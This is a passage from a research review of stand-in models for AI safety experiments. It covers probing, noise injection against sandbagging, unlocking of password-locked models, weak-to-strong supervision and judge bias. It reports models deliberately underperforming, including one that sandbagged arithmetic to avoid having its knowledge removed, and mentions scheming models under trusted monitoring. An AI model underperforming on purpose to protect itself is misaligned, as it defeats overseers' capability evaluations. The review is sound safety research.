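Zhang and colleagues provide the best evidence that the distribution of inference compute matters as well as the amount. Their chess model, Allie, predicts how long a human player would think about each position. They used this prediction to decide how much Allie should search:

number of simulated continuations = c × predicted thinking time

The result is rounded down to a whole number, and c is a constant. If c were 10, for example, Allie would explore 20 continuations in a position where a person would think for 2 seconds, and 120 where they would think for 12. The researchers set c so that Allie explored 50 continuations per position on average. For comparison, another version explored 50 in every position, and a third did not search.

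They tested these versions and two other systems in 7,483 online games against 2,412 people. They divided the opponents into bands of 200 rating points and measured the gap between Allie's performance and the average rating in each band.

| Version of Allie | Average gap | Largest gap | Performance against 1100-rated players | Performance against 2500-rated players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 127 | 351 | 1134 | 2136 |
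| Same search in every position | 80 | 166 | 1180 | 2318 |
| Search matched to thinking time | 49 | 95 | 1196 | 2528 |

The two searching versions used the same amount of computation on average, so the improvement from 80 to 49 came from using more of it where people think longest. For the weakest players, however, the version without search was the closest match. This fits what Jacob and colleagues had suggested earlier, that stronger players plan more deeply.

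Allie learned from human games and received its opponent's rating as an input. Without search, its performance still ranged from 1134 to 2136, so most of its adjustment to weaker opponents came from the rating input. Zhang and colleagues added search to make Allie stronger against experts. These results therefore don't show that reducing search makes a strong player imitate a weak one convincingly.

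Search also changed Allie's strength much more than its overall resemblance to people. It raised performance against 2500-rated players by almost 400 points, but the share of human moves that Allie matched across all skill levels rose only from 55.7% to 55.9%. For players rated 2300 and above, where one would expect deeper planning to matter, Allie matched human moves better with search than without it.

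A similar method might work for language models. An experimenter could set a large model's reasoning limit for each question according to how much the small model writes when answering it. But the large model could still use facts and methods that the small model never learned.

### Comparing models at equal accuracy

None of these studies compares a large model at low reasoning effort with a smaller model of equal accuracy, question by question. A researcher could do this by running the large model at several effort levels, choosing the level where its score matches the small model's, and calculating κ and CAPA on new questions.

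The questions should vary independently in how many steps they require and how obscure their facts are. If less reasoning mainly removes long chains of inference, the large model will do better than the weaker one on questions that take few steps but use obscure facts, and worse on questions that take many steps but use only familiar facts. These differences could cancel out in the total score, so the researcher should report results for each group.

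## Is the missing ability absent, or present and unused?

A model that answers 75 to 47 + 38 did not carry the ten. Researchers have to examine the network or interfere with it to find out whether the model could have done so.

Jiao and colleagues did both with Maia-2, the chess model that takes the players' ratings as input, to decide between two hypotheses. At a low rating setting, the model may represent less about the position, or it may represent just as much but use it differently when choosing a move.

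### Chess concepts at low and high ratings

They ran Maia-2 on positions from Lichess games at all 11 rating settings, always giving both players the same rating. They kept the roughly 1.15 million positions in which the model blundered at the lowest setting but chose the best move at some higher setting and at every setting above that. For each position, the board and the weights stay the same, so only the rating can explain the change of move.

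They then listed 172 chess concepts that a program can check on the current board without looking ahead. Of these, 128 are about whether a piece on a particular square has more attackers than defenders. The others include forks, pins and exposed kings. In 93.6% of the positions, the model failed at low settings to deal with at least one of these concepts, such as a threatened piece, but dealt with it at high settings.

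To find out whether Maia-2 represents a concept, they trained linear probes. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a learned weight and adds up the results:

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + b

Here h₁, h₂ and so on are Maia-2's 1,024 activations at the point examined. The weights w and the constant b come from training on positions where the answer is known, and a positive score means the concept is present. Half of the test positions contained the concept, so guessing would give 50% accuracy.

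The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy almost didn't change with the rating. For a typical concept, the standard deviation of accuracy across the 11 rating settings was 0.57 percentage points. Probes trained at the highest setting were about 93% accurate at the lowest, so the model represents the concepts in much the same way at both.

This is evidence that Maia-2 keeps these concepts at low ratings, but its design made losing them unlikely anyway. The model first extracts features of the board without using the ratings. The ratings then affect two further blocks, which add to those features rather than replace them. Information about threats that is easy to read before the ratings are used will probably stay easy to read afterwards. Plans several moves long might still disappear at low ratings, but the 172 concepts do not cover them, and Jiao and colleagues leave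 them to future work.

The probes also lack a baseline from an untrained network. The concepts are facts about the board, which is the model's input, so a probe might detect some of them before the model has learned anything. Karvonen's probe for players' skill, for example, worked to some extent on an untrained network.

A model may also be unable to use information that a probe can find in it. The small model that cannot carry still gets the last digit of 47 + 38 right, so it must combine the 7 and the 8 somehow. A probe could probably detect from its activations that the two digits add up to more than nine, even though the model never uses this information. The probe result would then look like evidence of hidden knowledge of carrying, which the model lacks.

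### Recovering the best moves

Jiao and colleagues therefore tested whether Maia-2 could find better moves using what it represents at low ratings. They retrained only the output layer, which turns the final activations into a score for each move. For each of 71 concepts with enough suitable positions, they trained a separate output layer using the best moves as the correct answers.

In another test, they left the weights unchanged and steered the model with a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into thousands of features. They took the features most closely associated with a concept and multiplied them by factors of 2 to 20. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen features. The table shows how often the model picked the best move.

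| Rating setting | Unchanged | Random features | Concept features | Retrained output layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1200 | 14.4% | 16.3% | 42.7% | 82.8% |
| 1200–1399 | 44.3% | 45.6% | 57.3% | 85.4% |
| 1400–1599 | 62.1% | 62.9% | 69.8% | 87.0% |
| 1600–1799 | 77.9% | 78.1% | 81.9% | 88.3% |
| 1800–1999 | 89.4% | 89.4% | 90.7% | 91.2% |

The rise from 14.4% to 82.8% occurred on positions that the researchers had selected because Maia-2 solves them at high ratings, so its weights were already certain to contain a way of finding the best moves. The selection also leaves out every position that Maia-2 gets wrong at all ratings, where the ability may be absent. The 82.8% therefore doesn't estimate how much of Maia-2's weakness comes from unused knowledge.

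Retraining on the best moves might also have taught the model something new. To limit this possibility, Jiao and colleagues trained another set of output layers using only activations from the highest rating setting. These layers still found 80.0% of the best moves at the lowest settings, so the improvement did not depend on training them on activations from those settings.

However, the way the researchers grouped the positions may have given the output layers a hint. Each layer trained only on positions where a particular concept was present and the best move dealt with it. If the concept is a poorly defended enemy piece on e5, the best move will often be to capture it. An output layer could learn to favour that capture and do well on the test positions, which were filtered in the same way. A weak human player would also solve many more puzzles if told there was a piece to win on e5.

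On positions chosen for other concepts, the layers did worse on average than the unchanged model at all but the lowest settings. Jiao and colleagues take this as a sign that each layer had restored the use of one particular concept rather than made the model stronger in general. One would also expect this result if the layers had learned shortcuts.

Steering gives a smaller improvement, but one that is harder to explain as new learning. Multiplying an inactive feature leaves it inactive, and steering random features had almost no effect. But steering also involves a hint, though a weaker one, because the researchers chose features to suit the relevant concept and set their number and strength by checking which gave the most correct moves on training positions.

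The most useful control would be a separately trained weak model, which Jiao and colleagues do not probe. A researcher could train a network with Maia-2's design only on games between low-rated players, then apply the same probes, retraining and steering. If retraining also raised this network's accuracy to about 80%, the Maia-2 result would be little evidence of hidden ability. If accuracy rose to only 40%, the case for unused knowledge would be much stronger. Maia 1100 could serve as a rough substitute, although its design is different.

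### Models that answer wrongly for "Bob"

Researchers can probe a language model for the correct answer itself rather than for concepts that might lead to it. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight models on 12 sets of two-choice questions. The models learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic mistakes when it contained the name Bob. On addition questions, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high, so he would accept 95 as the answer to 47 + 38 and reject 85.

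The probes were trained only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt. On these questions, the correct answer and the model's answer are nearly always the same, so a probe could learn to track either. Testing the probe on Bob's questions shows which one it learned. A probe that tracks the truth will accept the correct answer, 85, while one that tracks the model's answer will reject it.

They measured the chance that a probe gives a randomly chosen true statement a higher score than a false one, which is 0.5 for a guess. On Bob's hard questions, the best kind of probe reached 0.79. For comparison, probes trained to predict Bob's own answers reached 0.53, and probes trained and tested on Alice's answers reached 0.87. The probe therefore recovered

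(0.79 − 0.53) / (0.87 − 0.53)

or about three quarters of the difference. When the test questions were no harder than the training ones, it recovered 89%. Results varied by task, from 81% for hard additions to 49% for hard subtractions and 40% for hard science questions.

Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth, but probes in later layers sometimes tracked Bob's wrong answer. Someone who examined only the last layers of a stand-in might therefore conclude that it had lost an ability it still had. When Mallen and colleagues retrained all the weights instead of a small add-on, the best probe recovered 69% rather than 76%.

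Like the small model that never carries, Bob makes rule-based mistakes, but the researchers invented the rules rather than copying a weaker model's answers. They also trained each model on Alice's correct answers, so training favored keeping the truth available, as it does in a password-locked model. Some newer methods for extracting such knowledge train a separate model to interpret the activations, while *Split Personality Training* (2026) trains a second persona inside the same model.

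### Adding noise to an underperforming model

Tice, Kreer and colleagues (2024), in *Noise Injection Reveals Hidden Capabilities of Sandbagging Language Models*, tested whether random noise, which normally makes a model worse, could improve a deliberately weak one. A model that underperforms on instruction relies on both its knowledge and whatever makes it follow the instruction. If noise disrupts the instruction-following before it does much harm to the knowledge, the model's score will rise. An ordinary model has no instruction to underperform, so noise should only lower its score.

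They added a random number to every weight, drawn from a normal distribution with mean zero. They raised the standard deviation from 0 to 0.01 in steps of 0.0001, and repeated this with five different sets of random numbers. They then divided the best accuracy they saw by the accuracy without noise, so a ratio of 2 means that noise doubled the score.

Most of the models underperformed because of a prompt. Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B, for example, were instructed to perform like a less intelligent model and to get about three quarters of the answers wrong. The table shows some of the results, including the weakest. AI2 is a set of school science questions, and WMDP tests hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. Both offer four options per question.

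| Model | Test | Ratio, normal prompt | Ratio, told to underperform |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | AI2 | 1.03 | 1.97 |
| Llama 3 8B | WMDP | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| Mistral 7B | WMDP | 1.05 | 2.48 |
| Phi-3-small | WMDP | 1.03 | 1.20 |
| Phi-3-medium | AI2 | 1.03 | 10.29 |

Noise worked at least partly for every combination of model and test, but it raised the scores of Llama 3 8B and Phi-3-small on WMDP by only about a fifth. It was also unreliable with just one set of random numbers. On the GSM8K word problems, only 58% of attempts with a single set raised an underperforming model's score by more than the normal model's largest gain from noise. Tice and colleagues expect weaker effects on harder tasks, because noise may destroy a complex ability before it disrupts the underperformance.

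Some of the larger ratios exaggerate how much knowledge the noise revealed. Phi-3-medium improved tenfold on AI2, so it must have scored below 10% before the noise. A model that scores 5% by avoiding correct answers would rise to 25% if noise made it guess at random, which is a fivefold improvement without using any knowledge.

The smallest ratios are doubtful for a different reason. Taking the best of about 500 noisy tests favours lucky results, and luck raises the ratio more when the starting score is low. Six lucky answers raise a score of 90 by a factor of 1.07 but a score of 40 by 1.15. A genuinely weak model might therefore come close to the 1.18 that Llama reached on WMDP. Tice and colleagues compared underperforming models only with the same models performing normally, so their results don't show how noise affects a genuinely weak model.

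Two of their other tests are closer to how researchers build stand-ins. In one, they told Llama 3 8B, which normally gets about 75% of AI2 questions right, to score no higher than a given percentage, and it adjusted its score accordingly. Noise raised its score by more than 10% whenever the limit was below 70%, so the effect was not limited to models that fail nearly every question.

The other experiment used a version of DeepSeek that imitates Pythia-1B unless the prompt contains a password. Adding noise to the model raised its GSM8K score without the password but not with it. GSM8K is not multiple choice, so random guessing cannot explain the gain. This is the most direct evidence that noise can undo an imitation of a weaker model, although it comes from only one imitating model. Adding the same noise to Pythia-1B itself would be an easy way to check whether it reacts differently.

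Noise also raised the accuracy of a model that underperformed without being told to. Mistral Large read a document stating that its developers would remove its knowledge of arithmetic if it scored above 5%. Without noise, it scored 66.6% on 30 word problems. Two of the five sets of random numbers raised its score to 100%, and in those two cases its written reasoning no longer mentioned the consequences of a high score.

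### Unlocking a model with manufactured activations

A researcher who has some correct answers can search for a change to the activations that brings out the ability. Steering vectors usually come from activations recorded while the model performs well, but someone testing a suspicious model may have no such recordings. *Activation Flow* (Tan, Le and Williams-King, 2026) instead calculates what the activations would have to be for the model to answer correctly.

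They start with up to 40 multiple-choice questions and their correct answers. For each question, they take the model's score for every option and raise the correct option's score until it is clearly the highest. They then look for a single vector that they can add to the activations of all the questions, at one layer, to bring the model's scores close to these targets. They build it up in small steps, each of which approximately solves

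J × Δx = Δs

Here Δs is the desired change in the scores, Δx is the change to the activations, and J describes how strongly each score responds to each activation. Many vectors Δx satisfy this equation. The best version of the method uses only the five directions that affect the scores most. Finally, the researchers use the resulting direction to steer the model on new questions.

The experiment used three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each was locked in two ways, once with a prompt telling it to answer incorrectly and once with training to answer incorrectly unless it received a password. The locked models averaged 5% accuracy on new science questions. With 40 labelled questions, the method raised this to 85%, compared with 88% for ordinary fine-tuning on the same questions and 92% for the unlocked models.

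If disabling the locks had only made the models guess, they would have scored 25%, so most of the improvement requires knowledge of the answers. The models are unlikely to have learned this from the 40 questions. For the Qwen model, the method sets only 3,584 numbers, while the fine-tuning it was compared with adjusts about 10 million. The improvement also carried over to a second set of science questions not used in the search, where the average score was 68%, compared with 79% for the unlocked models.

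The method was weakest on Mistral 7B, which reached 69% with the prompt lock and 72% with the trained lock, both about 20 points below its unlocked accuracy. With four labelled questions, the trained lock held almost completely, and accuracy was 31%. With one labelled question, the method could make a model simply repeat that question's answer letter, as one version did on 65 of 100 questions.

Mistral's trained lock also shows that a failed unlocking attempt is weak evidence that an ability is absent. Steering the locked model with activations recorded when it performed well left accuracy at 2%, while steering it with the manufactured vector raised accuracy to 72%. Across all the models, the manufactured directions were almost unrelated to those from real recordings, so different changes to the activations can restore an ability.

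The locked models score far below chance, so they do not imitate weaker systems. Researchers could test whether the method also works on a stand-in by applying it to a model that imitates Pythia and to Pythia itself. A large gain for the stand-in and a small one for Pythia would show that the stand-in had kept an ability Pythia lacks.

### What should each technique leave behind?

The table lists the predicted results of these tests for each technique, based on how the technique weakens a model. The predictions are for a skill that the original model has and the target lacks. The table lists the two ways of altering activations separately.

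| Technique | Can a probe find the correct answer? | Does noise in the weights raise the score? | Checked so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | Yes | Yes | Noise, on several models |
| Training on a weaker system's outputs | Usually, in the middle layers | Yes | Noise, on one imitator of Pythia-1B; probes, only on invented mistakes |
| Steering | Yes, at least up to the steered layer | No | Neither |
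| Ablation | Only before the removed part, or if other parts also carry the information | Rarely | Neither |
| Early checkpoint | No, if the skill has not formed | No | Only noise in activations, which raised one score |
| Less inference compute | Yes for facts, no for steps the model never worked out | No | Neither |

"Neither" means that none of these studies ran the test on models weakened in that way. Maia-2 does not fit neatly into one row. Changing the rating it is given resembles prompting because the weights stay the same, but Maia-2 learned how weak players move by training on their games.

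The prediction for steering follows partly from how a probe calculates its scores. Steering adds the same vector to the activations for every question, so it shifts every probe score at that layer by the same amount and preserves their order. A researcher can therefore restore the probe's accuracy by adjusting the constant b. Later layers may still lose the information. Adding noise to the weights should not recover the missing ability, because the experimenter is still adding the vector. Removing the vector restores the original model at once.

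Ablation can permanently remove information if no other part of the network carries it. Retraining the output layer would then recover little. But if an ablation only stops the model from using an intermediate result, a probe may still detect that result in earlier layers.

When a model is degraded by reducing its inference compute, the result depends on what the probe is meant to detect. A model that has to answer 47 + 38 − 21 − 12 + 30 immediately may represent 85, the result of the first step, but never reach 64, the result of the second. A probe would then find 85 but not 64. A manufactured activation might make this model choose the correct option on the labelled questions, but it could not easily replace calculations that differ from one question to the next. Letting the model write out its steps would be a simpler test of whether it has the ability.

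Of these stand-ins, only an early checkpoint should resemble a genuinely weak model in every test, provided it comes from before the skill began to form. A slightly later checkpoint can give misleading results, as with Dahiya and Blondin's early Pythia checkpoint, which improved under noise although it was not hiding anything.

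## Does the choice of stand-in change the result of a safety experiment?

Two supervisors can each label 60 of 100 sums correctly and still lead an experimenter to opposite conclusions. The best evidence comes from weak-to-strong training experiments, which test whether a strong model (the student) ends up better than its weak supervisor. The result depends partly on which of the supervisor's mistakes the student can learn to copy.

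### How much of the gap does the student recover?

Burns and colleagues ran this experiment with models from the GPT-4 family. They used 22 language datasets, a set of chess puzzles, and the task of predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. They made each supervisor by fine-tuning a small model on correct labels. The supervisor then labelled new examples, and they fine-tuned a larger model on those labels. They also fine-tuned a copy of the larger model on correct labels to estimate the best score it could reach, which they call the ceiling. The performance gap recovered (PGR) combines the three scores:

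PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

If the supervisor scores 60, the student scores 75 and the ceiling is 90, the PGR is 0.5. A student that scores the same as its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

Even with genuinely weak supervisors, PGR varied a great deal between tasks. On the language tasks, the largest students often had a PGR above 0.5. In chess, it was close to 0 with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 0.4 when supervisor and student were closer in size. For chatbot replies, it was usually about 0.1.

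The students copied some of their supervisors' mistakes. A student often agreed with its supervisor on more examples than the supervisor got right, so the two must have shared some wrong answers. Larger students copied fewer mistakes than smaller ones, despite having more capacity to copy them. Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models have trouble fitting the errors of small ones, at least with limited data. The researchers could also discourage copying by rewarding the student for confident predictions, even when these contradicted the supervisor's labels. With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, this raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8.

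### Random and systematic mistakes

Addition shows why the kind of mistake matters. One supervisor never carries, and another gives random wrong answers to 40 of the 100 sums, chosen at random. The table shows how many of each supervisor's labels a student would match by following each of two rules.

| Rule the student follows | Labels matched, random mistakes | Labels matched, supervisor never carries |
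|---|---|---|
| Add correctly | 60 | 60 |
| Add without carrying | about 36 | 100 |

When the supervisor's mistakes are random, correct addition fits the labels best. The student could memorise the 40 wrong answers, but that wouldn't help it with new sums. When the supervisor never carries, the wrong rule fits every label, so training pushes the student towards that rule. The first student could score 100 on new sums and the second 60. If the ceiling is 100, the PGR is 1 in the first experiment and 0 in the second.

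Burns and colleagues tested this contrast on SciQ, a set of science questions. They recorded a mid-sized model's activations and trained linear probes on them. The supervisor was a probe that could use only some of the activations, while the student could use all of them and so could reproduce the supervisor exactly by ignoring the rest. The student copied many of the supervisor's mistakes and improved on it very little. When they instead flipped correct labels at random until the labels were as accurate as the supervisor, the student did substantially better than its labels.

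They also added random mistakes to the labels of a supervisor that the student could reproduce. The student reached roughly the accuracy the supervisor had before the noise. In the addition example, suppose 20 labels from the supervisor that never carries are chosen at random and replaced with nonsense. On average, its score falls from 60 to 48. A student that filters out the nonsense scores 60, an apparent improvement of 12 points, but it still cannot carry.

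Burns and colleagues also tested ordinary fine-tuning on six equally accurate sets of labels. One set came from a real weak model. Each of the others had errors on a different group of questions: random ones, the longest, the shortest, those a strong model was least sure about, or those it got right most confidently. The PGR varied widely between the sets. Students quickly learned the errors on long questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

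In the most extreme test, they added a remark to every prompt saying whether the supervisor thought the answer was correct. The student could then match its training labels just by repeating the remark. Average PGR fell from around 0.2 to 0.002, and from around 0.8 to 0.046 when they rewarded confidence. No realistic supervisor is that easy to copy, but the test shows that a student may copy its supervisor even when it could do much better.

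A stand-in that fails at random makes weak supervision look more effective than it is, but one with a single simple misconception could have the opposite effect if the target's real mistakes are harder to learn.

### What has later work confirmed?

The basic effect does not depend on OpenAI's models. EleutherAI, a research group that works on open models, found that Llama 3 8B consistently outperformed a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen supervisor across 21 datasets. Most of the group's attempts to increase the gain failed, and only a version of the confidence reward showed possible signs of helping consistently.

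The amount of training data also matters. Burns and colleagues reasoned that, with unlimited labels, a student would imitate its supervisor perfectly. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) cites experiments by Busbridge and colleagues in which adding more teacher-labelled examples eventually eliminated the student's advantage over its teacher, even when the student was much larger. A stand-in could therefore match its target's result with a thousand labels but not with a million.

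Theorists have begun to explain which mistakes get through. Moniri and Hassani (2025), in *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, show that a student can learn a task's easy features from its teacher and rely on its own earlier training for features the teacher cannot capture. Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, give an exact formula for a simple kind of linear student:

student's error = error the student would make with correct labels + part of the supervisor's error that the student can represent

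They compare two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error, 5, but the student's error is 3 in one and 6 in the other. These numbers fit a supervisor whose error has two parts, of sizes 4 and 1, and a student that would have an error of 2 even with correct labels. The student's error is then 2 + 1 = 3 if it can represent only the smaller part, and 2 + 4 = 6, worse than the supervisor's, if it can represent only the larger part.

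For such a student, a stand-in has to match the target only on the mistakes the student can learn. An overall κ counts all mistakes equally, so the stand-in with the higher κ may be the worse choice for a particular student. Li and Cai also prove that unlabelled data alone is not always enough to identify which supervisor will teach a student best, so the experimenter may need some correct labels. Their proofs cover linear learners, and their experiments use only synthetic data.

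Human supervisors may make mistakes that are unusually easy for a language model to copy, because models learn from so much human writing. Burns and colleagues list this as a major difference between their experiment and the problem they want to solve. *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tests a related difficulty with datasets in which something such as what people believe is more prominent to the model than the truth. None of the truth-eliciting techniques tested was reliable on these datasets.

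Methods developed with one supervisor may also fail elsewhere. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had Claude agents search for better ways to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on a 0.5-billion-parameter model's labels. The agents reached a PGR of 0.97 on judging chat replies, while two researchers had reached 0.23 after a week of tuning existing methods. But one of the agents' best methods improved Claude Sonnet 4 by only 0.5 points in Anthropic's training system, which was within the noise. Wen and colleagues say the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular models and data. They attribute the small gain here to weak signals from the student rather than the choice of supervisor, so the result does not isolate the supervisor's effect.

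The supervisor's strength can also determine whether a safety technique works. *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision* reports success from combining fine-tuning with reinforcement learning. Fine-tuning alone was not enough when the supervisor was much weaker than the student, according to the abstract published by MATS, a research fellowship.

### Does a supervisor need to differ from its student?

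Goel and colleagues examined how the similarity between supervisor and student affects the gain from training. They paired each of four supervisors (1 to 3 billion parameters) with each of three students (7 to 9 billion) and trained all 12 pairs on 15 language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's answers were using CAPA, which counts matching wrong answers and adjusts for chance.

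Students gained more on tasks where they were less similar to their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. But much of this reflected differences in accuracy. After Goel and colleagues accounted for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student, the correlation weakened to −0.35, so similarity explained about 12% of the remaining variation.

The averages show where students could improve.

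| Model | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Student before training | 75.1% |
| Supervisor | 79.2% |
| Student trained on the supervisor's labels | 82.5% |
| Student trained on correct labels | 86.3% |
| Either the supervisor or the student trained on correct labels is right | 89.2% |

The "weak" supervisors had already been fine-tuned on the tasks, so they started out ahead of their students. Some of the students' gain may therefore have come from learning what the supervisors already knew. The last two rows differ by 2.9 points, the share of questions that the supervisor got right and the student got wrong even after training on correct labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels got 42.2% of these questions right, so supervisors sometimes pass on knowledge that a student lacks.

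Most of the gain came from abilities the student already had. In cases where the supervisor was wrong but the student trained on correct labels was right, the student trained on weak labels was right 71.9% of the time.

### Do judges favour similar models?

In a second experiment, Goel and colleagues used nine models to judge answers from 39 models to 8,707 difficult questions. Each judge decided whether an answer was right without seeing the correct one. Judges gave higher scores to models that resembled them, with an average correlation of 0.84 between similarity and score. After accounting for the judged models' accuracy, the correlation was still between 0.35 and 0.65, and the effect was generally larger for smaller judges.

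As a judge, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 71% of Qwen2.5 7B's answers and 67% of Llama 3.1 70B's, although Llama was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%). Kim and colleagues' explanation is that a judge will mark a wrong answer as right if it makes the same mistake as the model it is judging. In their tests, judges overestimated the accuracy of models weaker than themselves, especially models from the same company or family.

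Evidence is mixed on whether judges generally favour models from their own family. *Play Favorites* (2025) found this preference in GPT and Claude judges but not in Llama or Mistral judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) compared how different judges rated the same candidates and found the preference in every family tested. In that study, 61% of the preference was associated with judges assigning higher probability to text from their own family.

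Goel and colleagues say their results do not establish that similarity causes either effect. Testing that would require making a model less similar to another without making it less capable. This is hard to do with stand-ins, because degrading a model usually changes both its similarity to other models and its capability.

### What if the stand-in is a weakened copy of the student?

None of these studies used a degraded copy of the student as its supervisor, so the likely effects are a matter of inference.

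The student would probably learn little from such a stand-in. It could already give nearly all of the stand-in's correct answers, so few questions would fall into the 2.9% that a real weak supervisor could answer but the student could not. The stand-in would also tend to share more of the student's mistakes than an unrelated weak model does. Goel and colleagues' results would then predict a smaller gain from the stand-in, although the correlation they found between ordinary models is modest and may not extend to degraded copies.

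The stand-in's mistakes might also be easier to copy. If an experimenter makes the stand-in by attaching a small add-on to the student's weights, the student could reproduce it exactly by learning the same add-on, which would lower the PGR. This resembles the probe experiment in which the student could imitate its supervisor perfectly. But if the experimenter adds noise to the weights instead, the stand-in's mistakes may be too irregular to copy, and the PGR could be higher than with a real weak model. For studying human supervision, mistakes that are easy to copy might even be more realistic than a small model's.

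Some training methods could look better than they are when a degraded model stands in for a weak supervisor. *Trust Functions* (2026) describes a method that uses a supervisor's activations to predict which of its labels are correct, then trains the student only on those. A degraded model may still represent the right answer internally, as the models that answer wrongly for "Bob" did. The method could then find the stand-in's mistakes by detecting knowledge that a genuinely weak supervisor would not have.

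A related stand-in could also pass on more than its labels. In subliminal learning, a model instructed to love cats can pass this preference to another model through unrelated number sequences. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) notes that the effect is most consistent when teacher and student come from the same model, although *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) finds that they need not share starting weights, training data or design. A stand-in might pass on its tendency to underperform in the same way. The risk is probably greater with long written answers than with yes-or-no labels, which leave little room for hidden patterns.

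A weakened copy of the student would be an especially unreliable judge of the student's answers. Suppose the student scores 90 out of 100, the stand-in scores 60, and a judge accepts only answers that match its own. The stand-in would accept 60 of the student's 90 right answers. If it also kept the student's ten wrong answers, it would accept all ten. An unrelated judge with the same score would accept about 54 right answers and almost no wrong ones. An experiment with the stand-in would therefore suggest that weak judges miss every mistake.

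*Preference Leakage* (2025) supports part of this inference. It measures how much a judge favours models trained on data from a related model. The bias averaged 23.6% when the data came from the judge itself, 19.3% when it came from a model that inherited from the judge, 8.9% when it came from another model in the judge's series, and 2.8% when it came from a different series in the same family. A distant relative would therefore probably be a safer starting point for a stand-in than the student itself, although these judges were not degraded copies.

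Building the stand-in from a different company's model may not be enough to avoid shared errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different companies on one test, compared with 0.07 between leading judges and open-weight ones. If degraded models keep these shared errors, a stand-in made from any leading model could overlook the same mistakes.

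### Using a real older model instead

An experimenter can avoid these problems by using a model that is actually weak. The online essay *AIs at the current capability level may be important for future safety work* gives two reasons why models as capable as today's could remain useful after much stronger ones exist.

The first is trust. Developers may be unable to rule out that their strongest models are scheming against them, so the best models they can trust might be no more capable than current ones. They could use trusted models to monitor stronger ones. They could also train bad behaviour into a trusted model and test whether a detection method can tell the altered model from the original, but this test fails if the original was already misaligned. Finally, they could plot how an ability grows across trusted models and check whether a stronger model falls suspiciously below the trend.

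A degraded version of an untrusted model could not safely fill these roles. If the original was scheming, prompting it to do badly would not remove its aims, and it might still be able to pursue them. The degraded version's artificially low score would also distort a trend meant to show how ability normally grows.

The other reason is cost. In the essay's example, an experiment requires a million runs of a model, plus AI labour equivalent to 1,000 runs to set it up. If a smaller model costs a hundredth as much to run, it may be worth using ten times as much labour to adapt the experiment to it. The total then falls from about 1,001,000 runs of the large model to the equivalent of 20,000. Real trade-offs will be messier, according to the essay.

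However, the essay predicts that future developers will have new, cheaper models about as capable as today's, so it does not directly argue for keeping old ones. The case for keeping the originals is stronger when an experiment is meant to imitate a particular past system or repeat an earlier result. New small models may also be trained on stronger models' outputs, which could make their mistakes less like those of an older model with the same score.

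Old models have practical limits too. GPT-2 can read only 1,024 tokens at once, far too few to judge a long proof or a record of an AI agent's work. Many older models never learned to use tools or return answers in a fixed format. An experiment that counts every badly formatted verdict as a mistake will measure poor formatting rather than poor judgment. Wen and colleagues chose their weak model partly because it did better than chance on their tasks, which some older models would not do.

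Fine-tuning an old model on the required format may help, but it can also change the mistakes the experimenter wants to preserve. Shortening the material changes the task. Experimenters can instead run the old model on the items it can handle, check a stand-in against those results, and then use the stand-in for the longer items. But the check would cover only short items, and the stand-in might fail differently on long ones.
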